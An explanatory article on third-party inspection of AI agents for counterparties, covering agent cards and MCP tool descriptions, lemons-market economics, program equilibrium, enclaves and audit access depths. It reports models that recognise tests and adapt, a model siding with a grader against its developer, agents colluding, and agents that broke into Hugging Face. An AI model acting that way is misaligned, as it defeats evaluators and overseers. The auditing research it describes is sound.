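# Third-party inspection of AI agents on behalf of those who deal with them

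## What does it mean to inspect an AI agent for someone else?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that plans a task, acts through tools such as a browser or a payment account, observes the result and repeats. Some firms have begun to let their agents order from, share data with or hand work to other firms' agents. In third-party inspection, someone other than the two sides examines one side's agent and tells the other side what it needs to know before relying on it.

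An inspection involves three parties. The owner is the person or firm that runs the inspected agent and answers for it. The counterpart is another agent, along with the person or firm behind it, that must decide whether to deal with the inspected agent. The inspector examines the inspected agent and vouches for it to counterparts. It could be an auditor, a certifier, the operator of a marketplace or a machine built for the purpose. The inspector is useful because the counterpart usually cannot see how the inspected agent works, and the owner has reasons not to show it. One reason is the disclosure paradox, described by the economist Kenneth Arrow, in which a buyer must see a secret to value it but then no longer needs to pay for it.

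### What there is to examine

Inspecting an agent involves more than testing its language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model does the planning. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it, and it may also include checkpoints where a human has to approve an action. The scaffold supplies tools, memory and outside services.

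*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds the notion of an agent instance, meaning the model and its supporting software as set up for one user, with its own history, memory and tools. Two instances of the same model can behave differently and may deserve different treatment. A purchasing assistant that can only draft orders poses little financial risk, but the same model with a company card and a standing instruction never to issue refunds poses quite different risks to a counterpart. The inspected agent therefore has to mean the model weights, instructions, tools, memory and permissions together.

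### One case, from examination to withdrawal

Suppose a wholesaler's purchasing agent needs customs documents and finds a supplier agent that charges 100 in advance to prepare them. The wholesaler has never dealt with this supplier.

The supplier's owner goes to an inspector, who reads the agent's instructions, lists its tools and permissions, looks at what it keeps in memory, and runs it through a few hundred test orders to see how often it delivers. From this examination the inspector reaches a verdict, which may be a pass, a grade or a measured result. Here it is a pass. The inspector then issues a certificate, a signed statement that names the agent and gives the verdict, its scope (for example, prepaid customs work up to 100) and an expiry date.

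The wholesaler relies on the certificate. Before paying, its purchasing agent checks the inspector's signature, the scope and the date. It also checks that the certificate belongs to the agent it is dealing with, which is harder than it sounds. Some weeks later, the supplier's owner switches its agent to a cheaper model. The agent now taking orders is no longer the one the inspector examined, so she revokes the certificate, which means withdrawing it before it expires and telling those who rely on it. This sequence fits Chan and colleagues' definition of certification infrastructure as tools for making, verifying and revoking certificates.

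A "pass" leaves open what exactly the inspector vouches for, and three older human arrangements differ on this point.

- A credit rating is a rating agency's graded forecast of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. A highly rated borrower can still default, and one default does not prove the agency wrong, since it judged a likelihood.
- An app-store approval is admission to a market: the store's operator has checked an app against the store's rules and lets it in. The operator does not forecast how well the app will serve any given customer.
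- A web certificate vouches for an identity, in that a certificate authority confirms that the holder of a certain cryptographic key controls a certain domain name. A swindler who owns a domain can obtain one as readily as an honest shop.

The wholesaler mostly wants a forecast of whether this supplier will deliver, but it can't use that forecast unless it also knows which agent it is dealing with.

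### What agents publish about themselves

Without an inspector, the purchasing agent relies on the supplier's description of itself. Two protocols set the usual format for such descriptions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, lets a model find and call tools, each with a name, an input format and a plain-language description. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets agents find and call one another through an "agent card", a file in which the owner lists the agent's skills, its address and how to log in. Google Cloud's technical reference *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the card as "a self-describing manifest for an agent".

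Mittal (2026) reports in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that both of these formats tell a caller how to invoke a skill but have no field for how often the agent gets the task right, what evidence backs the claim, or when someone should check it again. A reliable agent and one that overstates its reliability therefore publish the same advertisement.

A2A allows an owner to sign the card. A valid signature shows that the card came from the holder of the key and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that its claims are true. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, point out that a correctly signed card may still contain deceptive claims about what the agent can do. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, advises them to verify the signature and then decide separately whether the organisation behind the key should get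 the work. In MCP, a tool's author can add optional labels that mark it as, for example, read-only, but these are only hints. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that an untrusted server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared 19,200 tool descriptions from 2,214 MCP servers with the code behind them and found a mismatch in 9.93%. Overclaiming was the most prominent fault. They also counted undeclared side effects, as when a tool described as a weather lookup also stores the user's queries and sends them to an analytics service. The figure is an estimate because their checker relies on a language model, and much of the mismatch may come from outdated documentation rather than intent to deceive. The purchasing agent can be misled either way, because it reads the description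 and cannot see the code.

### Why good agents may leave the market

One tool description in ten is a nuisance, and Mittal argues that things get worse if nobody checks. He takes the argument from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. The seller of a used car knows its quality but the buyer doesn't, so buyers offer a price that suits the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, which lowers the average quality and then the price again. This can continue until only the worst cars are for sale.

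Mittal replaces cars with agents. Each provider has either high or low reliability, knows which, and can advertise anything for free. If callers trusted one kind of advertisement more than another, every provider would switch to it, and it would no longer distinguish between them. Callers therefore end up treating all providers as average. If reliability requires spending money on computing power or careful testing, a provider that spends it looks the same to callers as one that doesn't and earns the same, so no provider spends it.

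The remedy in his model is a credential that costs unreliable providers more than reliable ones. Let *g* be the extra income from being thought reliable, *k* the credential's cost to a reliable provider, and *k* + *c* its cost to an unreliable one. Reliable providers will get the credential if *k* ≤ *g*, and unreliable ones will stay away if *k* + *c* > *g*. When both conditions hold, the credential separates the two groups, and it pays to become reliable again as long as the investment costs no more than *g* − *k*. An independent party's signed evaluation is one such credential. The inspector's concern is *c*, because if an owner can easily coach a bad agent through the tests, *c* is near zero and the pass carries no information.

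Mittal's paper is conceptual and reports no new measurements. He set the providers in his simulation to be right either 55% or 92% of the time, so it can only illustrate the theorems. Existing data don't show a collapsed market. Shi and colleagues found no mismatch between description and code in about nine out of ten descriptions, though a tool can match its description and still do its job badly. There is also not yet much of an open market on the A2A side. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 agent cards, though such a scan would miss cards in private catalogues. The lemons argument is best read as a prediction about what happens when strangers' agents trade at scale without any verification.

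One feature of Mittal's account does apply directly to inspection. His typical bad provider runs on a weaker model, believes it can do the work, and returns a fluent but wrong answer. It doesn't mean to deceive anyone, so an inspector who looks only for bad intent would approve it.

### Checking for oneself, and asking around

The counterpart could inspect the agent itself (peer inspection). In full peer inspection, the owner opens the agent to the party it is bargaining with, and runs into the disclosure paradox. A lighter form requires no access. The purchasing agent sends a small job whose answer it already knows and checks the result. Mittal recommends such tests but notes that good ones are expensive to design and that it is wasteful for every caller to repeat them, when many callers can share one inspector's evaluation. The tests also do little against a patient cheat, who can complete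 the small test job and then take payment for a large one without delivering it.

Reputation is another substitute for inspection. It depends on what earlier customers report, while an inspector examines the agent itself and can do so before it has any customers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, observes that having to build a reputation tends to favour incumbents. It also notes that victims of a private data leak may struggle to trace it to the agent responsible, so reputation reacts slowly.

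Fake reviews are a more immediate problem. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for listing and rating agents on public blockchains, with more than 170,000 registrations by May 2026. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as coordinated fake identities. Fabricating or destroying a reputation cost a median of about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. Without the flagged reviews, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid feedback left. The standard also provides for a separate registry of independent checks on agents' work, where inspectors would file their verdicts. Xiong and colleagues found no live deployment of this registry on any of the three chains.

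This bad result comes from one young system, and reputation can work better where reviewers must prove they paid for something. Even there, reputation would not help the wholesaler judge a supplier that opened last week.

### What a verdict is worth

An example with invented numbers shows what the inspector adds. The wholesaler pays 100 in advance for the customs documents, which are worth 130 to it. Of the supplier agents available, 70% always deliver and the other 30% keep the money without delivering. There are no refunds, and the wholesaler and supplier will not deal with each other again.

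A reliable supplier brings the wholesaler a gain of 30 and an unreliable one a loss of 100. Its expected gain from paying a supplier at random is

0.70 × 30 − 0.30 × 100 = 21 − 30 = −9.

So the wholesaler does not trade, and seven suppliers in ten lose a sale that would have left both sides better off. The wholesaler breaks even when the probability of reliability *p* satisfies 30*p* = 100(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 100/130, or 76.9%, only about seven percentage points above the market's 70%.

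Akerlof's spiral appears here too. At 70% reliability, the wholesaler would prepay at most 0.70 × 130 = 91. If the work costs an honest supplier 95, it will refuse that price and leave, while a supplier that never meant to deliver will accept it.

Now add an inspector who passes 95% of reliable agents and 10% of unreliable ones. The second number is her false-pass rate. For 1,000 suppliers the results are:

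| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Unreliable | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| All | 695 | 305 | 1,000 |

Of the 695 that pass, 665 are reliable, so a pass raises the probability of reliability from 70% to 665/695, or 95.7%. The expected gain from paying a supplier with a pass is

0.957 × 30 − 0.043 × 100 ≈ +24.4.

The wholesaler trades after a pass. After a fail, the probability that the supplier is reliable is 35/305, about 11.5%, so the wholesaler walks away, and the 35 reliable suppliers who failed lose the trade. The wholesaler gains an average of 16.95 per supplier across all 1,000, including those it turns down. Without the inspector it gained nothing, so 16.95 is the most it would pay to have a supplier inspected.

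The inspector doesn't have to be very good in this market. The 665 reliable suppliers with a pass bring in a total of 19,950, which is enough to cover the losses from 199 cheats. She could pass almost two-thirds of the unreliable agents and the wholesaler would still come out slightly ahead, because the market was so close to breaking even without her.

If good suppliers have already started to leave and only 30% of suppliers are reliable, the same inspector would pass 285 reliable agents and 70 unreliable ones per 1,000. A pass would mean an 80.3% chance of reliability and an expected gain of about 4.4. A false-pass rate above roughly 12% would stop trade altogether.

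## Why would an agent not simply open itself to its counterpart?

Inspectors cost money and make mistakes, and two agents might be able to do without one. Unlike a person, a software agent can give its counterpart a copy of its own workings. If the wholesaler's purchasing agent could read the supplier's agent in full, it might work out for itself whether the customs documents will arrive.

### Two programs that read each other

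*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the best-known argument for an agent opening itself to its counterpart. It concerns the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players meet once and each either cooperates or defects. Each earns *a* if both cooperate and *d* if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns *c* and the other earns *b*, where *c* > *a* > *d* > *b*. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, because *c* > *a* and *d* > *b*. Both therefore defect and earn *d*, although both would prefer *a*.

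Tennenholtz lets each player submit a program instead of a move. A shared computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's text before choosing. Suppose both players submit this program: if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect. The texts match, so both cooperate and earn *a*. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most *d*. Neither gains by switching, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a program equilibrium. He also proves that, in any game, programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as it would be if all the others set out to punish it.

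A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is brittle, since renaming one variable would end the cooperation. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a more robust program. With a small probability it cooperates outright, and otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Without the small probability, two such programs would simulate each other forever. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, work with a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs both cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's.

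Language models can now play these games too. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes models that exchange programs before play and write code that parses the opponent's program and adapts to it.

Full access may not be necessary. Duclaux and colleagues also ran Prisoner's Dilemma experiments in which each program got only partial information about the other, and the programs cooperated more when they had more information. The researchers present this as a warning, because agents meant to check one another could use the same openness to collude, but the result is encouraging for a counterpart that wants to trade.

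### Obstacles to opening up

The first problem is that the counterpart could copy what it sees. The supplier's instructions may contain its method for classifying goods, which could be the reason it does better work than its rivals. A wholesaler that can read the method can use it and stop paying the supplier.

The instructions probably also contain the lowest price the agent may accept. Suppose this minimum is 80, which is also the supplier's cost, and the going price is 100. A wholesaler that has read the instructions offers 81, and the supplier's margin falls from 20 to 1.

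Exposed internals also help an attacker. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of two countries close to war over territory. The second country's army is either weak or strong, and has a weak point in one of two places. If the first country knew that the army was strong, it could offer a better split of the territory and both would avoid fighting. But inspectors who come to assess the army's strength also learn where its weak point is. That knowledge makes a sneak attack a sure gain, whereas without it the attacker would have to guess, and would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. So a strong country keeps the inspectors out, and if the first country thought strength unlikely enough to begin with, they fight. An AI agent's weak point might be a phrasing that gets past its refund rules, which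 anyone with a copy of the agent can search for at leisure.

The counterpart may also be unable to understand what it is shown. Tennenholtz's program fits on one line, but the behaviour of an agent built on a language model depends on billions of numerical weights, and nobody can find a promise to deliver by reading them. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated beforehand. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of the other side's code. That makes program equilibrium more practical, but an approximate reading gives the wholesaler much less assurance than a proof would.

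Finally, the code shown may not be the code that runs. The Effective Altruism Foundation describes two robots that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but unless something ties the program's output to the robot's finger, the program can output one decision while the robot presses the button for the other. Tennenholtz avoids much of this problem by assuming that the shared computer runs the same text the other player reads. He remarks that this computer can be viewed as a mediator, so the original argument for managing without a third party already relies on one. The supplier and the wholesaler have no shared computer, and the supplier can send a clean copy of its agent while running a different one.

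### Arrow's paradox, premise by premise

The copying problem is the disclosure paradox, and it rests on four premises.

1. A buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth before seeing it.
2. A buyer who has seen it has it, and cannot give it back.
3. A buyer who has it no longer needs to pay, and the seller cannot cheaply stop him from using it.
4. The seller foresees all this.

It follows that the seller shows nothing and no sale takes place, even where both sides would have gained.

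Patents and non-disclosure agreements are meant to remove the third premise. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, argue that they do this badly, because the seller has to notice the misuse, prove it and go to court, and in principle has to watch every later use of the information. The researchers cite a study of 1,600 start-ups which found that many investments did not happen because the founder was wary of imitation. They propose removing the second premise instead.

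In the model, a secret is worth *ω* if the buyer invests in it, and only a fraction *α* of that if the seller exploits it alone. Take *ω* = 100 and *α* = 0.4. Without protection, the buyer can take whatever the seller shows. If the seller shows half, the buyer gets 50 and she keeps 40% of the other half, which is 20. If she shows everything, he gets 100 and she gets 0. If she shows nothing, she keeps 40. She therefore discloses nothing, and the additional 60 that the buyer's investment would have produced is lost.

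Now each side sends a software agent into a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The seller's agent shows the buyer's agent everything. If they agree on a price, the enclave releases the secret to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either backs out, it deletes the session. The buyer can no longer take the secret for free, so the agents have something to bargain over. Stephenson and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. With *s* for the seller's payoff and *b* for the buyer's, the agents

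maximise (*s* − 40) × (*b* − 0), subject to *s* + *b* = 100.

The product is largest when both gains are equal. There is 60 to share, so each side gains 30, and the seller ends with 70 and the buyer with 30. In general the seller's share is (1 + *α*)/2.

The exact split depends on the two sides bargaining on equal terms, but any split that gives the seller more than 40 and the buyer more than 0 leaves both better off than if the seller disclosed nothing. The arrangement can also work when the buyer's agent makes random errors in what it pays. Stephenson and colleagues model this with a budget cap to limit overpaying and a seller's agent that rejects low offers. If the seller's share is 0.6 and secrets are worth between 0 and 1, the buyer still gains on average until the errors reach a size of 0.6. Without the cap, that limit falls to 0.4.

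The model cannot supply hardware that withstands attack or a buyer's agent that can tell a good invention from a bad one. Some of its authors work for a crypto investor and for firms that build on such hardware, so their optimism about the hardware deserves a little caution.

### Buyers that forget

When the enclave deletes its session, the buyer's agent in effect forgets what it saw. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, 2024) had already tried this in a simulated market stocked with passages from 725 research papers. They gave buyer agents 110 questions to answer on a budget. Vendor agents replied to a question with whole passages and prices. The buyer agent read the passages and chose which to buy, and the marketplace erased the ones it turned down.

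The models chose better when they could read passages before buying. GPT-4 bought the best passage and nothing else about 17% more often than when it saw only the titles of papers and sections. The gain was about 18% for Llama 2 and about 5% for GPT-3.5. In runs of the whole market with Llama 2, buyers who could read first also got better answers for the same money. Without reading first, buyers got no further improvement in their answers after spending about 50 credits. These models are long out of date, and GPT-4 was the judge, although in a check of 50 of its judgements it agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other.

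The experiment leaves open how a vendor could know that a buyer had forgotten. The marketplace wiped the agents' memories, and the vendors had to trust the marketplace.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) considers what changes when an agent can prove that it has forgotten something. It imagines a pill that erases chosen memories and leaves a sign that the person took it. In its version of Arrow's paradox, an American agent offers the KGB a list of names. The KGB pays through an intermediary and holds him while it checks the list. If it doesn't want the list, it takes the pill and gets its money back. No such pill exists, but software in an enclave could commit itself to deleting what it has seen. On ordinary hardware, that commitment gives little assurance because the owner may have kept a copy.

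Forgetting bears on bargaining limits as well. Schlegel and Sun describe a shopkeeper who meets the same customer on two days. The customer values the good at the same amount *v* on both days, and *v* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A shopkeeper who remembers charges 0.30 on the first day and doubles the price if the customer buys, because the purchase reveals that *v* is high. Customers foresee this, so only those with *v* of at least 0.60 buy on the first day. Those between 0.30 and 0.60 wait for the second day, when the price is still 0.30. Expected revenue is

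0.4 × (0.30 + 0.60) + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.45.

A shopkeeper who provably forgets charges 0.50 on both days, sells to half the customers each time and earns 0.50 in total, which is more than he earns if he remembers. On the same assumptions, a customer gains an average of 0.325 over the two days if the shopkeeper remembers, but only 0.25 if he forgets. Credible forgetting therefore helps the party that can commit to it, but does not necessarily help the other party.

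### Why a verdict is easier than a sale

All three of these works concern the sale of information. The wholesaler wants customs documents, not the supplier's method, and the supplier's instructions matter to it only as evidence of whether the documents will arrive. Arrow's first premise therefore has much less force here. A buyer of a secret has to see it because that is what he is paying for, whereas the wholesaler can let someone else inspect the evidence and report the conclusion. It can't reconstruct a classification method from the word "pass", so it has nothing to forget, and nobody has to put a price on the method.

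The inspector sees the method, so the owner has to worry about what she might do with it. But she is only one person, and she can come from outside the customs business.

Reporting an agent's properties without showing the agent also has a weakness, because the report can omit something the counterpart did not think to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and gets proof that the item on offer can lift 10,000 pounds and burns little fuel. He buys it and finds that it is an elephant. The proof was sound, but he had not thought to ask about feeding. A counterpart that can only ask questions about an agent it cannot examine faces the same problem. An inspector who examines the whole agent can notice what the counterpart would have missed and then report on the properties that matter.

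A verdict can also leak valuable information, sometimes through a single fact. Stephenson and colleagues note that news of a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have been enough to steer rival wartime programmes away from dead ends. More often, the information leaks over several questions. Suppose the supplier's lowest price is a whole number from 1 to 128. The wholesaler asks the inspector whether the agent would accept 64. If it would, the wholesaler asks about 32, and if not, about 96. Each answer halves the range, and since 2⁷ = 128, seven answers give the exact number. Allowing each counterpart only one question doesn't help if seven of them share their answers. The inspector has to decide beforehand which properties she will report on, and price limits should not be among them.

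### One inspection for many counterparts

The economist Douglas Diamond explained in a 1984 paper why lenders might leave it to a bank to check borrowers, an arrangement he called delegated monitoring. If *m* lenders each check the same borrower at a cost of *K*, they spend *mK*. If they appoint one monitor, they spend *K* once, plus a cost *D* of making sure the monitor does the job. Delegation is worthwhile when *K* + *D* is less than both *mK* and the loss from not checking at all.

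The same calculation applies to agents. In the market described earlier, having a supplier inspected was worth at most 16.95 to the wholesaler. If a thorough inspection costs 500, no single wholesaler will pay for it. Thirty wholesalers in the same position would together pay up to 508.50, which covers the inspection but leaves only 8.50 for *D*. Forty would pay up to 678, leaving 178. The supplier also benefits, because it opens itself to one reader instead of forty.

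Diamond's reasoning about *D* applies less well to inspection. His monitor is a bank that lends the money itself, owes its depositors a fixed sum and suffers a penalty if it pays them less. Spreading the loans over many independent borrowers makes a shortfall unlikely, so *D* shrinks per loan as the bank grows. An inspector who only sells verdicts has no money in the deals she approves, so taking on more suppliers gives her no extra reason to be careful.

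### What a refusal tells the counterpart

If an owner refuses inspection, counterparts can draw conclusions from that. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument, which economists call unravelling, in 1981. Suppose there are equal numbers of suppliers that deliver 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of the time, that inspection is free, and that everyone knows this. If no supplier has been inspected, counterparts assume each one delivers 60% of the time, the average. The 90% suppliers do better by getting inspected. The average of the rest then drops to 50%, so the 70% suppliers get inspected too, followed by the 50% suppliers, which counterparts would otherwise assume deliver 40% of the time. Only the 30% suppliers are left, so counterparts assume that any supplier refusing inspection is one of them.

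DiGiovanni and Clifton review the conditions under which a counterpart can't infer the worst from a refusal. If an inspection costs a supplier as much as 15 percentage points of reputation are worth, the top two groups still pay for it. The 50% suppliers would gain only ten points, so they don't, and a supplier that refuses could be in either the 50% or the 30% group. The counterpart may also doubt that the owner could have shown a verdict. A new supplier may not have found an inspector yet, and a bad supplier can claim to be in the same position. On the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied, nobody had put the registry for independent checks into service, so a counterpart there can infer almost nothing from an agent's lack of a verdict.

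Unravelling can also fail when disclosure is free and certainly possible, as in the war example. The strong country refuses inspection because the inspectors would learn its weak point as well as its strength. An inspector who reported only the strength would remove that reason for refusing. Narrower verdicts leave an agent's owner with fewer innocent reasons to refuse inspection.

### Could the agents manage without an inspector?

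DiGiovanni and Clifton make the strongest case that agents could simply open themselves to each other. In their framework, each player submits a device that fixes how the player will act and to whom it will reveal its private information. Both choices can depend on the other players' devices. If everyone submits the agreed device, they all disclose their information and carry out the agreed deal. If one player submits something else, the others reveal nothing to it and punish it. In equilibrium, the players can reach any achievable outcome that each expects to be at least as good as being punished, including the efficient ones. For example, a strong country can let inspectors in on condition that the other side's device rules out a sneak attack.

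They also construct a program that does this without requiring exact copies. Like Oesterheld's, it cooperates unconditionally with a small probability *ε*, which makes it slightly exploitable. A cheat can expect to gain at most *u* × ((1 − *ε*)⁻² − 1), where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. With *ε* at 1%, that is about 2% of *u*.

Whoever reads an agent's code may also read its secrets. To address this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that the agents place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other's full code and report back only what the devices permit. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that this needs no mediator, because the agents and their copies make all the relevant decisions.

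No third party passes judgement in this scheme, but someone has to build the box, and both sides have to believe that it deletes what it should and that the copies inside match the agents outside. The wholesaler wanted an inspector in large part to provide this kind of assurance. DiGiovanni and Clifton call the framework an idealised standard and say that neither human institutions nor AI systems yet have the transparency and ability to commit that it requires. Even if they did, the wholesaler and the supplier would still need to agree on whose box to use.

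## How can an inspector look inside without letting secrets out?

The inspector in the customs example read the agent's instructions, listed its tools, looked at its memory and ran a few hundred test orders. She could have settled for less access or asked for much more. More access lets her find out more, but it also exposes more of the owner's secrets if she is careless or dishonest.

### Four depths of access

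With the shallowest kind of access, which auditors call black-box access, the inspector can only send the agent jobs and read what comes back. This is enough to count how many test orders the agent completes. Outside assessments of general-purpose models mostly use only this kind of access, according to *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025). But models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and adapt their behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this weakens query-only tests, above all tests for deception.

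An inspector with grey-box access, meaning access to some of the agent's internals, can also read its instructions, permissions and memory, and perhaps the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. She would then find, for example, an instruction never to issue refunds, which test orders would reveal only if one went wrong. Four AI developers gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to internal models and those models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

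An inspector who has the model's weights (white-box access) can take measurements inside the model while it runs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) mentions probing the model's internal activity, steering it, checking the exact probability the model gave each word, and rerunning the model offline to confirm a result. The inspector can also retrain the model slightly to see whether this reveals a hidden ability. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued for this kind of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

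Training records and internal documents show how the model came to be the way it is. Apollo Research divides this access into three stages: testing intermediate versions of the model, inspecting the training data, and reviewing what the developer decided when it saw something odd. This access matters because a bad tendency may appear halfway through training and be hidden by the end. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo fine-tuned intermediate versions of an OpenAI model. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time and a late version 87%, an increase that an inspector with only the finished model would miss.

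Deeper access allows a stronger verdict, but the verdict's strength also depends on how much the inspector takes on trust. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is the best of current practice, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. They designed the scale for companies that build the most advanced models, but a certificate for a customs agent could also state how much the inspector took on trust.

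The supplier's owner can show an inspector the supplier's instructions, tools and memory, but it probably rents the model from a developer and has no weights or training records to show. The developer would also have to agree to the inspection, and developers guard their weights closely. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received an unencrypted copy of a leading developer's weights to keep a test secret.

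The inspector must also keep her test orders secret, because an owner who sees them can coach the agent to pass, making the result worthless. A good method has to protect the agent's secrets from the inspector and the test orders from the owner.

### Contracts and supervised visits

The oldest method is to give the inspector access in exchange for a promise of secrecy. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers on similar terms. The inspector's test questions need protection too. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that Google had long protected outsiders' test questions with contracts and with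 systems that keep no logs.

This method's advantage is that a person on site can investigate anything that looks strange. In March 2026, METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Nobody could have written a fixed test for these vulnerabilities beforehand.

However, the agent's owner sets the terms of the inspection. On 28 July 2026, METR published an outline of the questions outsiders should answer after an AI agent acts against people's intentions, and the access they might need. The next day, investigators agreed the scope of such an inquiry with OpenAI, whose agents had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. MINT Research reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, but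 that the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

Both sides still have to trust staff. The owner has to trust the inspector's staff not to talk, and would have trouble proving it if they did. Stephenson and colleagues found this weakness in non-disclosure agreements generally. The owner also has to trust that the inspector's computers are secure. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an inspector who holds many owners' secrets is an attractive target.

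### Sealed hardware

A secure enclave moves much of this trust from people to a chip. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and destroys that key when the enclave stops. Someone who runs the machine, or even takes it apart, finds only encrypted data.

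Remote attestation lets a model's owner check which program is running inside the enclave before sending it anything. Encrypted memory alone would not stop that program from sending the model to a rival. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. The chip signs the hashes together with a random number from the owner and a public encryption key. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old statement, and the matching private key stays inside the enclave. The owner uploads the model only if the hashes match those of the program it agreed to.

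A hash identifies a program without showing what the program does. Trask and colleagues therefore want the software to be open source and to compile to the same result for everyone, so that anyone can rebuild it and confirm the hash. They argue that the cloud provider and the chip's maker would then have to collude to break the arrangement. However, researchers have published several attacks that extract secrets from enclaves or interfere with the programs inside them.

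### An audit inside an enclave, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a complete inspection around these tools.

1. The inspector and a regulator agree on the test, which consists of some code and a set of questions.
2. An enclave starts from publicly available software, creates a pair of encryption keys, and issues an attestation covering both the software and the public key.
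3. The owner checks the attestation and uploads the model, encrypted so that only this enclave can open it. The inspector does the same with the test.
4. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, a walled-off area from which neither side's code can tamper with the rest. One overall result comes out.
5. The enclave signs a statement that ties the result to the hash of the model and the hash of the test. This statement goes into a transparency log, a public record that accepts additions but no deletions.
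6. Later, a customer wants to use the model. A new enclave fetches the statement from the log and stops if the owner loads a model with a different hash. Otherwise the customer sends an encrypted request and receives the answer with a signed proof that links the model, the request, the answer and the test result.

Such a proof would show the wholesaler that the model answering it was the one that was tested. If the answer was bad, the wholesaler could take the proof to the regulator as evidence that the test had missed something. The proof would not cover the supplier's other tools or show whether anyone sent the documents.

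The wholesaler still has to trust the hardware maker and the author of the test. The log shows a model's result on the test with a certain hash, but the questions stay secret, so nobody reading the log can tell whether they were any good. The design relies on the regulator for that.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, which they compressed to fit. They ran 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. The enclave ran on an ordinary processor (CPU) because the technology they chose did not support graphics processors (GPUs), which run language models far faster.

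| | CPU, in enclave | Same CPU cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Running the test in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as running it on the same CPU cores without one, mostly because it required renting a machine twice as large. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%. Using a CPU instead of a GPU added far more to the cost. Schnabl and colleagues give a figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but in their measurements that is the cost of the CPU without an enclave. With the enclave, the CPU cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

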